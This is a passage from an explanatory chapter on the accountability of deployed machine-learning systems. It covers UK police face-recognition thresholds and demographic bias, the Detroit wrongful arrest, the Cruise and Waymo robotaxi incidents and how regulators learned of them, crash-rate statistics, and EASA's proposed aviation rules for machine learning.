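If each face were represented by only two numbers, the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) would score 0.60. At a threshold of 0.9, the software would report the first pair as a match but not the second. Each product has its own scale, so a threshold of 0.8 in one is not equivalent to 0.8 in another.

In live recognition, a camera scans everyone who passes and the software compares each face with a watch list. *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales*, discussed below, concerned such a system. According to the court's media summary, reprinted in *Biometrics and automated facial recognition* (2020), the software alerts an officer when a face matches someone on the list and deletes faces that don't match. The officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person.

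In retrospective recognition, police compare a still image of an unknown person, perhaps from a doorbell camera, with a database of stored photographs. The software returns a list of candidates, ranked by similarity. Without a minimum similarity score, it always returns someone, even when the person is not in the database. A third method lets an officer photograph a person with a phone and run a search on the spot.

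In each case the officer gets two faces and perhaps a score, but no explanation of why the faces might belong to the same person. The score does not show which features match, and the numbers in the vectors do not correspond to anything readable, such as the width of a nose. The score is also not a probability, so 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the faces belong to the same person.

An officer can check a match by eye, much as the factory workers in the Siemens experiment compared a circuit board with a picture of a faultless one. But the software picks the closest resemblances from thousands or millions of faces, so its false matches are the strangers who are hardest for a person to tell apart from the suspect.

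### Alerts in a crowd of 30,000

Suppose 30,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on a watch list of 10,000 names. The software flags eight of the ten, and wrongly flags one in 6,000 of everyone else. That makes eight correct alerts and five false ones. The software is right about more than 99.9% of the crowd, but its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is only 62%.

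The false alert rate depends on the length of the watch list, because the software compares each passer-by with every name on it. If p is the chance of a false match in one comparison, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of a false alert for a list of N names is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ N × p

Here p is one in 60 million. The table shows what happens if the police change the threshold or double the list. The error rates for the two other thresholds are assumed.

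| | Correct alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 8 | 5 | 62% |
| Lower threshold (flags 9 of 10; 1 false alert per 1,000 people) | 9 | 30 | 23% |
| Higher threshold (flags 6 of 10; 1 false alert per 30,000 people) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| List of 20,000, still ten wanted people in the crowd | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| List of 20,000, twenty wanted people in the crowd | 16 | 10 | 62% |

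A longer watchlist always produces more false alerts, but it produces more correct ones only if the added people pass the cameras. Adding suspects from the other end of the country to a watchlist for a high street therefore mostly adds false alerts.

### The Bridges ruling

South Wales Police scanned the face of Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, in December 2017 and March 2018, once at a protest. He challenged the force in court, arguing among other things that it had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their work affects people of different races and sexes.

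The High Court dismissed Bridges's claim in 2019. *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* quotes a passage in which the judges saw no particular reason to assume that the software was more or less reliable for women or ethnic minorities. ID Tech Wire reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms the same year and found that some were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

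NEC supplied the software. A company witness told the court that the software's training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. But NEC kept the data secret, and an expert witness, Dr Jain, acknowledged that he could not say whether the system had a discriminatory effect.

In August 2020, the Court of Appeal reversed the decision (*R (Bridges) v CC South Wales*, 2020). It ruled that the force had breached its duty because it had never satisfied itself, through its own tests or anyone else's, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. The judges did not find that the software was biased. Megan Goulding, a lawyer at the campaign group Liberty, writes in *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2021) that, under the ruling, a public body cannot use a lack of evidence to show that it has met the duty. Bridges also won on other grounds, including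 that the law left officers too much discretion, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Police use of facial recognition technology infringes European Convention on Human Rights*.

Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, see the case as a dispute over who has to test an algorithm for discrimination, the government or the person it affects. Bridges could hardly do it, since he had neither the software nor its training data. The force had the software and did not need the training data to test it. The training data would not have settled the matter anyway, because a network trained on equal numbers of men and women can still make more errors on one sex. Companies also invoke trade secrets against people who ask for explanations under European data-protection law, but measuring error rates does not require companies to reveal any.

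### Error rates by group and threshold

A year after the ruling, London's Metropolitan Police obtained government funding for such a test. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested NEC's software and published the results in *Equitability study* (2023). The police summary, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, reports that the live system has settings at which differences between demographic groups are not statistically significant. But at the lower thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, false positives increased and affected significantly more Black people than Asian or white people, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

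The Police National Database uses a different product, made by Cognitec, for about 25,000 retrospective searches a month. For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the NPL tested this software on photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras and some police cadets. It searched a database of about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photographs, with equal numbers from six groups. The volunteer was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent from it for 3,914. In the latter, any match was false.

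In searches without a threshold, the correct person ranked first 99.9% of the time when that person was in the database. Results with a threshold differed sharply between groups.

| | Correct matches found at 0.9 | False matches at 0.9 | False matches at 0.8 | False matches at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 91.9% | 0% | 2.7% | 32.6% |
| Asian women | 96.9% | 0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
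| Black women | 90.1% | 0% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| White women | 92.1% | 0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 90.5% | 0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

News reports often quote the finding that false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women, which comes from the 0.8 column. That ratio is imprecise because the 82 white women account for only about 800 searches, so their 0.1% rate represents roughly one false match. The gap itself is not in doubt, and it grows in percentage points as the threshold falls. At 0.7 it is 57 points, although the ratio is only about five. The bias also takes different forms. Black men had few false matches at 0.8, but at 0.9 the software missed them more often than any other group.

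These differences affect how likely a match is to be correct. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for unknown women, 100 of whom are in the database. At a threshold of 0.8, the software finds about 99 of the 100, whether the women are Black or white. If they are all Black, it also returns a false match for about 89 of the other 900, so only 53% of the searches that return a match find the right person. If they are all white, it returns about one false match and 99% are right, but the officer reviewing the result sees the same kind of score in both cases.

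Error rates may be higher in real searches. The volunteers' photographs were generally good, whereas police often have only blurred footage. The real database is also about 100 times larger than the one in the test, which gives the software far more strangers to confuse with a suspect.

### A higher threshold, for one month

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Drawing on internal documents, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, because the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The council reversed its decision a month later.

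At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from 14,000 searches with possible matches to 3,500. The forces treated the difference as a loss, but these figures include false leads. In the NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of correct matches. If the same were true of police searches, nearly all the lost leads would have been false. Police searches may have lost a larger share of correct matches, because a blurred image of the right person can score low. The forces could have checked by following up a sample of the lost leads, which is the monitoring this decision needed.

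The Home Office, which is the ministry in charge of policing, and the chiefs' council both refused to say which threshold they went back to. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports a correct match rate of over 99% at the operational setting. In the NPL's results, that rate was 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85, 99.0% at 0.80 and 99.5% at 0.75, so the police were probably using 0.80 or less.

The government, not the software's maker, was responsible for this secrecy. Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, according to an official answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, but the government published the test only in December 2025. The data-protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard of the problem just a week before publication, despite regular meetings with the Home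 Office and police bodies. The database also ran version 5.5 of the software when version 5.9 was available. Cognitec said later versions had much less bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

The Home Office cited human review in its defence. A trained operator and then an investigating officer examine every possible match, and police must treat it as intelligence that needs corroboration, not as evidence. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database. But nobody had counted the people whom police questioned by mistake, and the government asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected anyone.

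According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, the inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, and that some acted without enough corroboration. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. Some users had submitted images that were blurred or contained several faces. Human review therefore catches some errors, but the police do not know how many, and Jabbour's experiment gave little reason to assume that it would catch most of them.

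### An arrest in Detroit

In the United States, failures of the review have led to wrongful arrests. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after face-recognition software wrongly identified him. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) calls it one of the first and clearest known cases of its kind. Williams sued, and in June 2024 the city settled, agreeing to pay $300,000 and change its rules. According to the ACLU of Michigan, the civil-liberties group that represented him, all three people known to have been wrongfully arrested in Detroit because of the technology, including Williams, were Black.

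Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a face match alone, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. Such a line-up may not be independent evidence, because the software has already picked someone who resembles the offender, and a witness who chooses that person may only be repeating the software's mistake.

The *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) also required the police department's civil rights division to audit, within 180 days, every case in which a face-recognition lead preceded an arrest or a warrant. The audit was to use a log of searches that began in February 2017 and cover arrests up to August 2023. If the only evidence was a match, or a match plus a line-up, the police must tell the prosecutor, who can pass the information to the defence (ACLU, 2024).

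Such an audit requires a log, and it can uncover cases that no defendant knew to challenge. But it checks whether arrests were supported by other evidence and does not measure how often the software was wrong. It also leaves out false matches that led to questioning but no arrest. The department audits itself, although a federal court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

These rules bind only Detroit. A white grandmother from Tennessee was wrongly jailed for nearly six months because of a face match, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. In November 2026, *Facial Recognition Systems*, published by CaraComp, which sells face-recognition software, reported gaps in the oversight of about 26,000 searches by New York's police.

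### The case for the cameras and the case against

Police argue that the technology finds wanted people whom officers would otherwise miss. By late September 2025, forces in England and Wales had scanned 13.3 million faces with live cameras and taken enforcement action 2,655 times, about once per 5,000 faces, according to a consultancy's figures in Jacques (2025), *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*. The Metropolitan Police ran a six-month trial with cameras on lampposts in Croydon, south London. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras, and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

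The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that those arrested included suspects wanted for rape and kidnap, and that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find people. The fall in crime is much weaker evidence, because comparing one area with its own past cannot separate the cameras' effect from that of other changes. Neither figure measures how many people the police stopped by mistake.

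One of those people was Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist in London. He says that after a false alert from a live camera, officers held him for 30 minutes until he could prove who he was. He brought a case against the Metropolitan Police.

Some objections would remain even if the software never made an error. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used it to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The Home Office presents this as a success, but the other 79 had apparently done nothing to justify an arrest that day. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, holds that the technology is too dangerous for police to use whether or not it is accurate (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*).

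Bias can also enter before the software runs. In 2025, ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people South Wales officers chose to check with a phone, compared with 7% of the local population and 11% of arrests, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026). A perfectly accurate algorithm would leave that gap unchanged. Similarly, the NPL says that in database searches, the choice of whom to search for can affect which groups appear among the candidates more than the algorithm's own bias does.

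Pete Fussey, who once independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal over the threshold raises the question of whether the technology is useful only if its users accept bias. The evidence does not quite show that, because live cameras have led to arrests at settings where the NPL found no significant differences between groups, provided police kept to those settings. But for the national database, the police chose more leads over less bias without establishing how many of the leads were useful.

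### Law and practice at the end of 2026

Britain has no law specifically about police face recognition, although 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live face recognition by March 2026. Existing rules on data protection, human rights and equality apply, but the Home Office calls them a patchwork. Big Brother Watch complains in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that the technology spread without specific legislation, and it wants the Metropolitan Police to stop using live face recognition until Parliament passes such legislation.

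Checks by regulators have had some effect. Essex Police paused its live face recognition cameras after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the ICO has audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part.

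In November 2026, the government announced plans for a law that would let police use the technology only where they believe wanted people might be present. It also promised independent tests for bias and a watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a force from using a system. The example of the two watch lists suggests that limiting where police use the technology could make alerts more reliable as well as less intrusive.

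The bill had not reached Parliament by 17 November, when William Webster, the official who oversees police use of biometrics, welcomed the plans in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He asked whether the watchdog would have enough money and who would decide whether a given use works. He had also seen forces use live cameras in different ways.

The Home Office plans to replace the Cognitec algorithm with one from Idemia. It expected the new software to enter service in 2026 but now says forces can introduce it from 2027. Its announcement describes the replacement as "without bias". A year earlier, it claimed only that the algorithm can run at settings with no significant differences between groups. The Cognitec software also returned no false matches for any group at a threshold of 0.9, so the threshold police choose for the new software, and whether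 they publish it, will matter a great deal.

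## Driverless taxis after their release

Driverless taxis record much of what their sensors detect and their software computes, and engineers can replay the recording after an accident, whereas police officers who get a face match cannot find out how the software arrived at it. Two American operators, Cruise (then part of General Motors) and Waymo (part of Alphabet, Google's parent company), had to replay such recordings after their cars endangered pedestrians. In both cases the company held the recordings, and outsiders depended on what it chose or was forced to release.

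### A collision in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light in San Francisco, next to a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars accelerated towards a crossing on the far side of the junction. A woman walked onto the crossing against the signal, passed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which ran her over and stopped. It then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

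Cruise hired an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical cause. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) builds a single timeline from Exponent's heavily redacted report and a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Times are in seconds before or after the Cruise car hit the woman.

| Time | On the road | In the car's software |
|---|---|---|
| −7.7 | The woman is walking across the Cruise car's lane | Predicts that she will be gone before the car arrives, so the car keeps accelerating |
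| −4.8 | She has reached the Nissan's lane | Predicts paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but does not consider that they might collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | A camera captures the impact, but the car does not slow down |
| −2.0 | | Stops tracking her, apart from brief detections |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | No braking |
| −0.25 | | Brakes and steers because something unidentified occupies the road |
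| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph | Classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops with the woman underneath | Starts to pull over 0.05 seconds later |
| 5.8 | The car is dragging her | Detects a slipping wheel and slows down |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good | |

The car could have avoided the collision at more than one point. It sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for anyone in a crosswalk. Exponent also calculated that the car would not have touched her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane the second time.

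Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that led the car to move again after the collision. The software misjudged where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. Cruise had programmed its cars to move out of traffic after a minor side impact, which is sensible. But the woman was so close to the front of the car that its body hid much of her from its laser sensors, and the software mistook the frontal collision for a side impact. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified them as part of a person.

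The car could have dragged the pedestrian up to 100 feet if the wheel had not slipped. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving by then. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that requiring the car to wait for their confirmation after hitting a pedestrian would have prevented the dragging, however the software had classified the impact.

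### What Cruise told the authorities

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Staff met federal, state and city officials that day, intending to play a 45-second video of the whole event and answer any questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles says it learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars.

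The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports also left out the dragging. Cruise first included it in the 30-day report on 2 November, when it also recalled 950 cars. Koopman argues that this lack of candour, more than the collision itself, forced Cruise to shut down its service.

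Later investigations also had limits. Cruise commissioned both reports, and Quinn Emanuel interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, adds that Quinn Emanuel's report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none at Cruise's owner, General Motors.

### Waymo and the school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign, and drivers must stop and wait. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car passing a stopped bus (Wessling, 2025, *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*). The car had come out of a side street, driven past the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

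NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 Waymo vehicles that could stop for a school bus and then drive off while its stop arm was still out. Waymo traces the fault to software features that keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It says they caused no such problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and moved it.

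Waymo had changed the model, while the buses and the law had stayed the same, so this was neither covariate shift nor concept drift. A monitor that compared new sensor data with old data would have detected nothing unusual.

Waymo's own monitoring detected that one of its cars had slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus on 22 September. In October, its engineers noticed that such events had become more common and traced the cause. The company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and decided on a formal recall on 2 December. It knew of 12 citations from traffic authorities and no collisions.

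Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that this account does not match the videos. Many of the cars did not visibly stop or even slow down, so a rule that makes a waiting car start moving cannot explain what they did. He also thinks that Waymo acted only under public pressure. According to the recall report, the problem was first detected before NHTSA's investigation, but Waymo decided to install a fix 13 days after the investigation began, so the dates do not show whether he is right.

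The school district in Austin, Texas, noticed far more illegal passes by Waymo's cars than anyone else outside the company because it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News (2026). It had recorded 19 by late November, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. NHTSA asked the company in an email of 24 November whether it would comply (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, by Topka), and Waymo declined to do so.

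### Whether the fix held

Waymo said the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin school district counted five more illegal passes in November, after Waymo had told it about software updates, and the total reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

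At least one of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the same bus. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The software had sensibly referred the question to a person, who answered it wrongly, so correcting the rule about blocking buses could not have prevented the error.

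In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the fix was complete. This is strong evidence that the problem continued, but the fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, so there could be more incidents afterwards simply because that period was longer.

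An outsider would need the number of incidents and the number of buses the cars met to compare the two rates. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it. By early December 2026, NHTSA had not said whether the fix was adequate, and the NTSB had not announced a probable cause.

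### Reconstruction and feature attribution

Engineers explain such an event by reconstructing it. They line up the sensor recordings with the objects the software identified, the paths it predicted for them and the path it planned for the car. They look for the first step at which the software's representation of the scene was wrong, then work out what would have happened if that step had been right. The finding that earlier braking would have spared the woman is a similar counterfactual, although it changes the car's action rather than its input.

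NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo to reconstruct every school bus incident. Each reconstruction had to include video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation until 30 seconds after it, synchronised with the car's planned paths, the predicted movements of other road users, and everyone's speed. Waymo also had to explain each decision briefly and add further views of the software's workings where the video did not make the behaviour clear.

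Shapley values, a form of feature attribution, could divide the score for "side impact" among the sensor readings that went into it, but they would explain only that one output. They would not show that the software had lost track of the woman two seconds earlier. Another of the main faults was that the software did not consider a collision between two other road users, and Shapley values cannot assign a share to a calculation that never took place.

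Conversely, reconstruction can establish that a learned model predicted the woman would clear the lane in time, but not what in the input led to the prediction. Attribution could help with that, and would matter more in a car that ran on a single neural network from sensors to steering, because there would be fewer intermediate results to replay. Koopman speculates that Waymo has moved towards such a design, which he expects to be harder to correct in unusual situations.

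A log is more faithful than an explanation calculated afterwards because it contains the values the software used, but the people who interpret it can still be selective. Koopman complains that Exponent judged the Cruise car by changing standards. For example, Exponent noted that a human driver could not have reacted in time to avoid the collision, but treated the car's failure to recognise a person under its wheels as a limitation of the technology. Exponent did concede that an attentive human would not have driven on after the impact.

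Outsiders could check part of Waymo's explanation. Austin's videos cast doubt on it because anyone watching could see whether a car slowed down. The videos could not show whether the software had failed to detect the bus, misread the stop arm or misjudged who was in the way.

### Crash reports and safety performance indicators

NHTSA's reporting rule, Standing General Order 2021-01, keeps the regulator informed about collisions. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The company told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). But passing a school bus without hitting anyone is not a crash, so a fleet could do it hundreds of times without triggering a crash report. NHTSA's letter to Waymo expressly allows for incidents that the order did not cover.

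Safety performance indicators are meant to catch such problems earlier. They come from UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles that Koopman helped to write. Each indicator is a measurement tied to one claim in the assurance case, with a limit beyond which the claim no longer holds. (Europe's proposed aviation rules, in the next section, show how a full argument of this kind fits together.) Indicators for the faults at Cruise and Waymo could look like this:

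| Claim | Indicator |
|---|---|
| Cars stay stopped for school buses | Share of buses with the stop arm out that a car passes |
| Cars keep track of nearby pedestrians | Number of pedestrians per 1,000 miles who vanish from tracking while still close to the car |
| Cars do not move after hitting a person | Share of collisions after which a car moves before a remote worker has checked |
| Remote workers answer correctly | Share of answers that a second reviewer finds wrong |

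Events such as passing a stopped school bus are far more common than deaths, so changes in their rate can be detected sooner. If a new release makes cars pass one stopped school bus in 100, the chance that a fleet meets 300 stopped buses without passing any is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A large fleet might meet that many within days.

The labels are hard to obtain. If a car's software fails to recognise a stop arm, it may not record that the car passed one, and the indicator will look better than it should. Austin's cameras solved this problem because they did not depend on Waymo's software. Most other places where Waymo operates may have no such cameras, and Koopman suspects many incidents there went unnoticed.

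An indicator also needs to lead to action when it shows a problem. Koopman argues that once the failures near school buses were clear, Waymo should have stopped driving near them until it could prove that it had solved the problem. According to NHTSA (2026), after problems around road works in 2026, Waymo restricted driving on freeways while it looked for the causes, and began to lift the restriction after updating its software. A similar restriction during school hours in Austin seems to have been technically possible.

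### Crash rates of driverless and human drivers

Waymo defended its record by saying that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers. Its researchers found about the same figure, a 92% reduction, in a comparison published in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. The comparison covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The researchers compared Waymo's crashes per mile with a human crash rate based on police records from the same cities. They adjusted the human rate for the districts where Waymo drives and for injuries not reported to the police.

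Waymo's employees chose these adjustments, but a 12-fold difference is too large for the adjustments to explain most of it. The comparison uses average human drivers, including people who are drunk or speeding, whereas Koopman thinks a driverless car should do at least as well as a careful and competent driver in every specific situation. Cars with a good average record can still have a bad record around school buses. The comparison also ended before the August 2025 release that Waymo blames for the school bus problem, so it contains no evidence about that release.

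Koopman compares Waymo with human drivers on school-bus violations. Austin had issued more than 7,000 violations to drivers in an area with about 700,000 residents, a rate he estimates at roughly 1%. Waymo had 24 violations with 200 cars, or 12%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a taxi spends more time on the road than a private car. According to NHTSA (2025), Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, or about 650 miles for each of the 3,067 recalled vehicles, which is perhaps three times what a private car covers. After a rough correction for distance, Waymo's rate would still be about four times as high. Austin also reports that 98% of the people who received a violation in the first school term did not receive a second one, whereas a fault in Waymo's software can recur in every car until the company corrects it.

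### Why counting deaths takes too long

Deaths are too rare for this kind of comparison. Suppose they occur independently at a rate of r per mile. The chance of no deaths in n miles is then

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

The 95% upper bound is the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no deaths. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so

r ≈ 3/n

A fleet that has driven 100 million miles without a death can rule out only rates above three deaths per 100 million miles. If the human rate is 1.09 per 100 million miles, the fleet needs about 275 million miles without a death (3 / 1.09 × 100 million) to show that it is no worse. That takes more than two and a half years at two million miles a week. A single death, even one the car did not cause, raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

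A fleet that is safer than human drivers can easily fail this test.

| Fleet's true death rate | Expected deaths in 275 million miles | Chance of no deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 3.0 | 5% |
| Half the human rate | 1.5 | 22% |
| One tenth of the human rate | 0.3 | 74% |

A larger fleet collects miles faster, but the calculation also assumes that the death rate stays constant, and each software release may change it. Waymo's faulty release was in wide use for about eight weeks, during which the fleet drove about 16 million miles. Even if nobody died, those miles alone could rule out only rates above 19 deaths per 100 million miles, 17 times the human rate.

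Earlier miles should count only in part, because most of the software stays the same from one release to the next, but by Waymo's own account the August release broke something that had worked before. If each old mile counted as half a new one, 100 million old miles and 16 million new ones would equal 66 million new miles, and the upper bound would be about 4.5 deaths per 100 million miles. But no one has a sound way to choose the fraction. It depends on what the update changed and which abilities rely on the changed parts, and Waymo did not foresee that a new prediction method would affect how its cars behave at school buses.

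Companies can partly make up for this by replaying recorded situations through each new release before installing it. These tests cover only the situations someone thought to include. Cruise staff called the sequence that led to the company's collision an "insane hypothetical", and Waymo validated its November update before most of the school bus incidents NHTSA identified.

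## Europe's proposed aviation rules for machine learning

Aircraft manufacturers need approval before a new system carries passengers, whereas Waymo could install new driving software across its fleet and account for the results afterwards. In the European Union, manufacturers apply to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which is writing rules that would require both explanation and monitoring of systems that use machine learning.

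### From guidance to a formal proposal

EASA wrote its older specifications for software that engineers program line by line. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, an extra requirement for a novel design. The agency issued it because its specifications for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover the explainability of AI.

In March 2024, EASA published a 283-page concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. It lists numbered objectives for developers, from collecting data to explaining a system's behaviour after a flight. EASA can refer to them in individual certification projects, but they are not law.

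The formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, followed on 10 November 2025. In it, EASA proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. A second proposal will apply this general framework to the separate branches of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA's terms of reference list the regulations that may change, from pilot licensing to air taxis and aerodromes.

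The comment period for the first proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to more autonomous systems and to software that learns by trial and error. An industry standard that could help manufacturers show compliance was still a draft on 2 October, with a target date of 31 December, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026).

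Industry reactions to the proposal differ. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, insists that humans must remain the only decision-makers. It warns against rules that could give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work, and calls "black box" systems unsuitable there. Regulatory staff at CAE, a flight-training company, describe the proposal more favourably, as high-level requirements that support the use of AI without prescribing a technology. EASA's proposal is partly in line with the pilots' position, since it would initially limit how critical an AI system's function can be, and would forbid safety-related systems to keep learning in service.

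### Levels of authority

A conference paper by EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels by how people and the software share the work. The landing systems in the last column are examples.

| Level | What the software does | A landing system at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Sorts recordings of past landings |
| 1 | Assists people | Shows the pilots where the runway is |
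| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | Steers the aircraft while the pilots supervise |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Lands with nobody watching |

The 2024 objectives and the 2025 proposal cover Levels 1 and 2. The head of training at a flight school told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035, so Level 1 matters most for now.

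The table below lists the objectives most relevant to monitoring and coverage of operating conditions. The descriptions follow *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) and *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026).

| Objective | What the developer must provide | Level |
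|---|---|---|
| DM-08, LM-16 | Evidence that the data represent the operating conditions and that verification covers all of them | 1 and 2 |
| EXP-05 | Monitoring of the model's inputs in use | 1 and 2 |
| EXP-06, EXP-07 | Monitoring of the model's outputs in use | 1 and 2 |
| HF-01, HF-03 | A system that forms its own representation of the situation | 2 |

The requirement in the last row comes from the guidance on teamwork between people and AI. A camera system that only shows pilots the runway would not need to meet it, but one that shares control of the aircraft with them might.

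### Learning assurance in place of code review

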